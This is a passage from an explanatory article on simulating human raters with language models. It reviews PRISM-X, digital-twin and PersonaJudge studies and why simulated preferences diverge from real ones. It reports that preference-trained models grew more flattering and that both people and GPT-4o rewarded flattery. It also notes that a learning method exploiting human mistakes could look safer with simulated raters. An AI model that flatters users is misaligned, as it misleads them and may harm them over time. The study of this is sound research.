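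All five simulators prefer the crayons, as the pool does. Only the last is right at every level, but it predicts individual labels less accurately than the one above it. This is because a simulator that is as inconsistent as the person it copies will sometimes depart from that person's usual answer when the person doesn't. Researchers who choose a simulator for how accurately it predicts individual labels will therefore tend to pick one that is too consistent.

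### The PRISM-X experiment

*PRISM-X* compared simulated people with real ones on both model rankings and individual choices. In September 2025 it re-recruited 530 people, born in 52 countries and living in 32, who had given their preferences for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person had four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they talked to four anonymous models side by side, then ranked and rated them.

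One model was an unchanged eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. The second was the same model trained on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third, a personalised model, was trained on the same data but also had a small set of learned numbers for each participant. The fourth was a Llama model with no further training, given a prompt that described the participant.

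The team then had GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographic details, their account of their values and their statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same topics before ranking the models.

Both versions largely recovered the overall ranking. The team converted each set of rankings into one score per model, using a Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. Simulated and human scores correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read people's conversations and 0.98 when it held its own. The first version swapped the personalised and pooled models at the top, but people hardly distinguished those two. With only four scores, a simulator can get a very high correlation just by separating the two better models from the two worse ones.

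The simulations were much less accurate about individuals:

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the person | Same order for a pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The last column shows the share of pairs in the same order, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the average Kendall rank correlation reported in the paper.

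The 32.3% is even weaker than it looks. The published odds imply that people ranked the personalised model first in about a third of trials, so a program that always picked that model would have done about as well. But this version of GPT-4o was also judging different conversations, and a model that did badly in the participant's conversation may have done well in the simulated one. The 40.1% is therefore a fairer measure of how well GPT-4o predicts a person's judgment.

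The human benchmark is probably too high because it compares rankings and ratings from the same session. A repeat after several days would probably give a lower figure. Part of the gap between 40.1% and 68.8% may therefore come from people's inconsistency rather than GPT-4o's mistakes.

### How individual errors disappear from the ranking

A simulator can be wrong about most people and still rank models correctly if its errors don't favour any model. *PRISM-X* contains an example. Although GPT-4o was instructed not to let the order of the models influence its ranking, it ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed one best in 7.2% after holding its own conversations. When it read people's conversations instead, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. People chose each position between 23.2% and 28.6% of the time, with a slight preference for the last.

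The researchers shuffled the order, so each model benefited from the first position about equally often. This mostly cancelled the position bias out of the overall scores, but the bias still affected individual rankings. In shuffled preference data, the same bias would act like random label flips and lower repeat agreement for a reason that has little to do with human hesitation.

Some of GPT-4o's biases resembled people's. GPT-4o and people favoured longer responses to a similar degree, and both rewarded flattery and specific advice. Shared biases like these help a simulator rank models as people do, even if the biases are undesirable.

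The simulated people were also too alike. When GPT-4o chose what to talk about, it favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Real participants also brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and news events from after GPT-4o's training. On every topic, the measured differences in meaning between people's messages were much larger for real participants than for simulated ones. The gap was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real conversations varied most.

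The simulated messages also differed in style. On a ten-point scale of naturalness, another language model rated people's messages 7.3 on average and GPT-4o's 2.3. GPT-4o wrote polished text, agreed readily with the assistant and often repeated details from its profile.

When real users talked to models, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other. Simulated users flattered more from their second message onwards, but the models responded by flattering less. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs with real ones. The DeepMind exploration studies avoided this problem by using existing prompts, but this means they can't show how people would react over a conversation.

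### Why personalised training gained so little

The human half of *PRISM-X* also gives evidence about how much raters' tastes differ. If people have strong, lasting differences in taste, a model that learns each person's taste should please them more than a model trained on everyone's pooled labels. The added benefit of personalisation was small. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the unchanged Llama and the personalised model 5.8 points above it, so pooled training accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. After full conversations, people didn't reliably rank the personalised model above the pooled one, and they were willing to pay only about 10 cents a week more for it.

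The simplest explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. The researchers suggest that shared preferences benefit most users, and had expected conflicting tastes to harm the pooled model more. Gopinadh and colleagues found that separate reward models helped much more, but they had designed their simulated raters to have opposing tastes.

But the gain from personalisation can be small even when users differ a lot, because it also depends on how well the method learned those differences. Suppose half of all users always want short answers and half always want long ones. A pooled model that always gives long answers satisfies 50% of them. A personalised model that identifies each user's taste correctly 55% of the time satisfies 55%. The gain is only five points, although the two groups want opposite things.

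The personalised model had limited data to learn from. PRISM contains about 68,000 ratings, or roughly 46 per participant. Its creators also instructed the models to keep responses under 50 words, so that length would influence the ratings less. Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement between raters in two other datasets, but PRISM's short responses would have given the personalised model little evidence of which participants like long explanations.

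The pooled model may also have partly personalised its answers without knowing who was asking. The researchers point out that people who returned to the same subjects and wrote in the same style would have given it clues. If physics enthusiasts ask technical questions and parents mention their children, a model can learn from the prompts alone to answer each group differently. The personalised model could then add little even if the two groups' preferences differed a great deal.

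Two other results suggest that some differences between people do last. When participants saw their 2023 statements of what they wanted from an AI, 92% agreed that the statements still described their preferences. This may overstate how stable those preferences are, since people easily agree with their own words, and a general statement doesn't determine which of two responses someone will choose. The personalised model also kept a clear advantage over the unchanged Llama after the team adjusted for response length, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The personalised model had therefore probably learned something about individuals beyond a general preference for longer text.

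None of this shows how much of the variation in preference labels comes from stable differences between people and how much from inconsistency in each person's choices. We would expect personalisation to help only a little if people were alike, if they differed but were too inconsistent to predict, or if the training method missed the differences.

### Does more information about a person help?

*PRISM-X* describes its simulation as a common but fairly simple approach, and other teams have given language models much more information. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their simulated "twins", covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share a news article.

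Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the simulated one, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model that knew only demographic details, 0.734 for one that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The personal information therefore added very little accuracy. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20, compared with 0.145 from demographics alone. The twins' average answer also differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of ten people would be about as accurate as the twins' average.

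Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, report better results. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also gave them surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 uses this material to predict how each person answered 150 questions from a long-running US social survey:

| Prediction | Same answer as the person |
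|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulated raters based on demographic details matched people's answers barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interviews and surveys closed most of the remaining gap between that accuracy and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

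The two studies may have produced such different results because they tested different things. Many of the survey questions in the second study concern religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in a life-story interview. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely. Even so, for about one question in ten, participants had directly stated the answer in their interviews, and for about four more in ten, the interviews gave a basis for inferring it. When participants instead played economic games for real money, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions, which were no more accurate than guessing the average choice. Peng's team mostly tested people on new tasks, and choosing between two explanations of the sky is probably more like those tasks than like answering a question about religion.

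*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested preference labels directly, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the source of the labels that trained DeepMind's 2024 simulator. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 new judgments on pairs of responses, choosing one response or "neutral". They then watched recordings of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. To simulate an annotator, the researchers gave a language model up to eight of that person's earlier judgments, with or without the explanations.

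In the setting the team recommends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight judgments with explanations, correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness labels and 55.8% of helpfulness labels, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% with no examples. Random guessing among the three labels would be correct a third of the time. The explanations helped most. Records of what annotators had clicked on and for how long often made the predictions worse.

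Some of the improvement was specific to the person. On average across settings, using the annotator's own examples instead of someone else's raised accuracy by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 points for helpfulness. But the method didn't reliably beat always predicting each annotator's most frequent label. An annotator who often answered "neutral" was easy to match by always saying "neutral", without reading the responses.

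He and colleagues also examined the labels on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. Their simulator recovered about 36% of these, only slightly more than the 33% expected from random guessing. Comparing it with a simulator of the majority, which would get all of these labels wrong, makes the result look stronger than it is. The test with other people's examples is better evidence that the simulator learned something about individuals.

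The study found one apparently stable trait, the tendency to choose "neutral". Among the ten annotators who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, those who often chose it on one task tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. Most preference datasets force a choice, so this difference between annotators would show up in them only as noisier labels.

The annotators didn't repeat any judgments after a delay, so nobody knows how accurate a perfect simulator could be. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who could also declare a tie, repeated only 68% of their own choices. If the annotators here were about as consistent, an accuracy of 58.1% would be closer to the limit than it first appears.

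### Randomness in place of variety

Simulated people often agree with each other too much, and the easiest fix is to make their answers more random. The added randomness can match the spread of answers in a population while making each simulated person less consistent than a real one.

Suppose every simulated rater chooses the crayons 95% of the time, while the real pool from the start of this section gives them 74.5% of its labels. Raising the sampling temperature to about 2.7 lowers each simulated rater's probability of choosing the crayons from 95% to 74.5%. Reversing 23% of the labels at random has the same effect. The simulated pool's overall split now matches the real one, but its self-agreement is only 62%, compared with 82% for the real raters. The simulated pool still has no physics enthusiasts, only parents who sometimes pick physics at random.

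In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that language models given a person's demographics and party followed the party line too closely when answering political surveys. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. The usual remedies (a higher temperature, an instruction to avoid stereotypes, or an invented life story) weakened the correlations, but largely by making the answers more random.

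The team measured the effect with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the answers the same people give on two occasions. For the simulations, this equals the inter-rater share of variance in preference labels. With the common remedies, the reliability of personas run on Qwen was only 33% to 59% of the human level. Simulated people crossed the scale's midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people questioned ten days apart. A researcher who surveyed these simulated people twice would conclude that many had changed their minds.

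The reverse adjustment, which makes each simulated person favour their most likely answer more strongly, restored consistency but made members of the same party answer almost identically. Bang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated person lasting traits: a level of political interest, a set of values, and certain issues on which they disagree with their party. They then made the answers more consistent and adjusted the totals to match published survey results. On Qwen, reliability rose to 95% of the human level, and simulated people switched sides in 7.4% of cases.

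These characteristics are random draws that don't describe any actual respondent, so the method can approximate a population's answers and consistency without predicting what a particular person would choose, as in the third row of the table at the start of this section. The method also needed different settings for different models. With the same settings on Gemma, simulated people were far too stable, switching sides in only 0.4% of cases. The study covers opinions on American politics, and choices between chatbot responses may follow less stable patterns.

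Simulations that use rich personal information can also be too consistent. Park and colleagues ran their interview-and-survey simulations twice for 200 people. The simulated people repeated 95% of their survey answers, while the real ones repeated 80%. In the economic games, the figures were 87% and 53%. The simulated answers also varied less from person to person than the real ones.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, found errors in both directions with a single model, GPT-4.1. They collected 29 tests in which 2,073 people chose between visual designs, such as app screens, and gave the model the same 78 sets of options. All three are affiliated with UXtweak, the research company whose platform hosted the tests.

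GPT-4.1 sometimes played one person at a time and sometimes produced answers for a whole group at once. The team measured how evenly the choices were divided using entropy, a standard measure of spread. If every choice had been between two designs, the averages would correspond to these splits:

| Source of the choices | Equivalent split | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 72–28 | 0.60 |
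| GPT-4.1 playing a group | 65–35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 playing one person at a time | 95–5 | 0.91 |

The splits and agreement figures are calculated from the published averages. They show that the same model can make a population look more divided or much more united than it is, depending on how researchers ask for the answers.

Adding personal details to a prompt doesn't necessarily make a simulated pool more realistic. In a study by Kuric and colleagues, GPT-4.1's choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks when the prompt described the group's ages, education and personalities, and in 46% when the description was generic. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 also made little difference. The study used images rather than text, so the exact rates may not apply to chatbot responses.

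A simulated pool can disagree as much as people do overall, but on different items. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation (2025)* tested whether simulated raters could predict which items would divide real ones. For each item, it sampled 100 written descriptions of people's values and estimated how often raters with those values would agree. The estimates had some predictive power, but the paper concludes that the method is not yet precise. A simulator that could reliably predict which items divide people would be much more useful for studying disagreement than one that matches only the average.

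### What a simulator leaves out

Better rater profiles and better-calibrated randomness could correct many of these faults. Other limits come from replacing people with a program, and researchers can't find them using the simulator alone.

A simulator makes a human error only if its model shares the error or its designers added it. A rater who knows little physics may choose a fluent but wrong explanation, while a model that can answer the question correctly may not. In the design study, people complained about unfamiliar words, but GPT-4.1's responses didn't include this complaint. In the economic games, simulated people stayed closer than real people to the choices that would earn the most money, even when the model was given the real people's interviews. A learning method that exploits human mistakes could therefore look safer with simulated raters than it would be with people.

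Simulators with fixed parameters also don't tire or learn. They label their ten-thousandth query the same way as their first, whereas a person may start to skim or get better at spotting errors. People's experience also changes between studies. The share of *PRISM-X* participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% two years later. Researchers can program a simulator to make more mistakes over time, but they have to choose how quickly. The experiment then tests how a method performs under that assumption and doesn't measure how tired people actually become.

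A simulator may also represent people poorly if its training data contains little about them. *PRISM-X* began with participants from many countries, but its sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. When a simulator answers for someone outside such samples, fluency is not evidence that the answer is right. To check it, researchers would have to ask the people concerned, because another simulator trained on similar data could make the same mistake.

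Even a simulator that reproduced every human label would capture only what people choose, which can differ from what they want. The parent might pick the crayon answer because it is charming, and later find that their daughter believes there are crayons in the sky. The label would record that choice accurately, even though the parent wanted their daughter to understand.

In a forum post about the 2022 overoptimisation study, its lead author, posting as leogao, acknowledged that the experiment doesn't directly capture any mismatch between the gold labels and human intent. leogao wrote that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system a training goal that matches what people want. A reply to the post separates three gaps: between the reward model's training data and the new responses it scores, between the data and what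 the reward model learned from it, and between the data and what people intended. An experiment with a gold reward model can measure the first two but not the third, because the researchers have defined the gold model's preference as the correct one.

Experiments with real raters have this third gap too, but researchers can look for it. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's preferences made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and people rated responses with those traits higher. The researchers warn that the same traits could harm users over months or years. They could test this by asking the participants later whether the conversations had helped. This follow-up isn't possible with simulated participants, because they have no experiences after the conversation that could show whether the advice was good.
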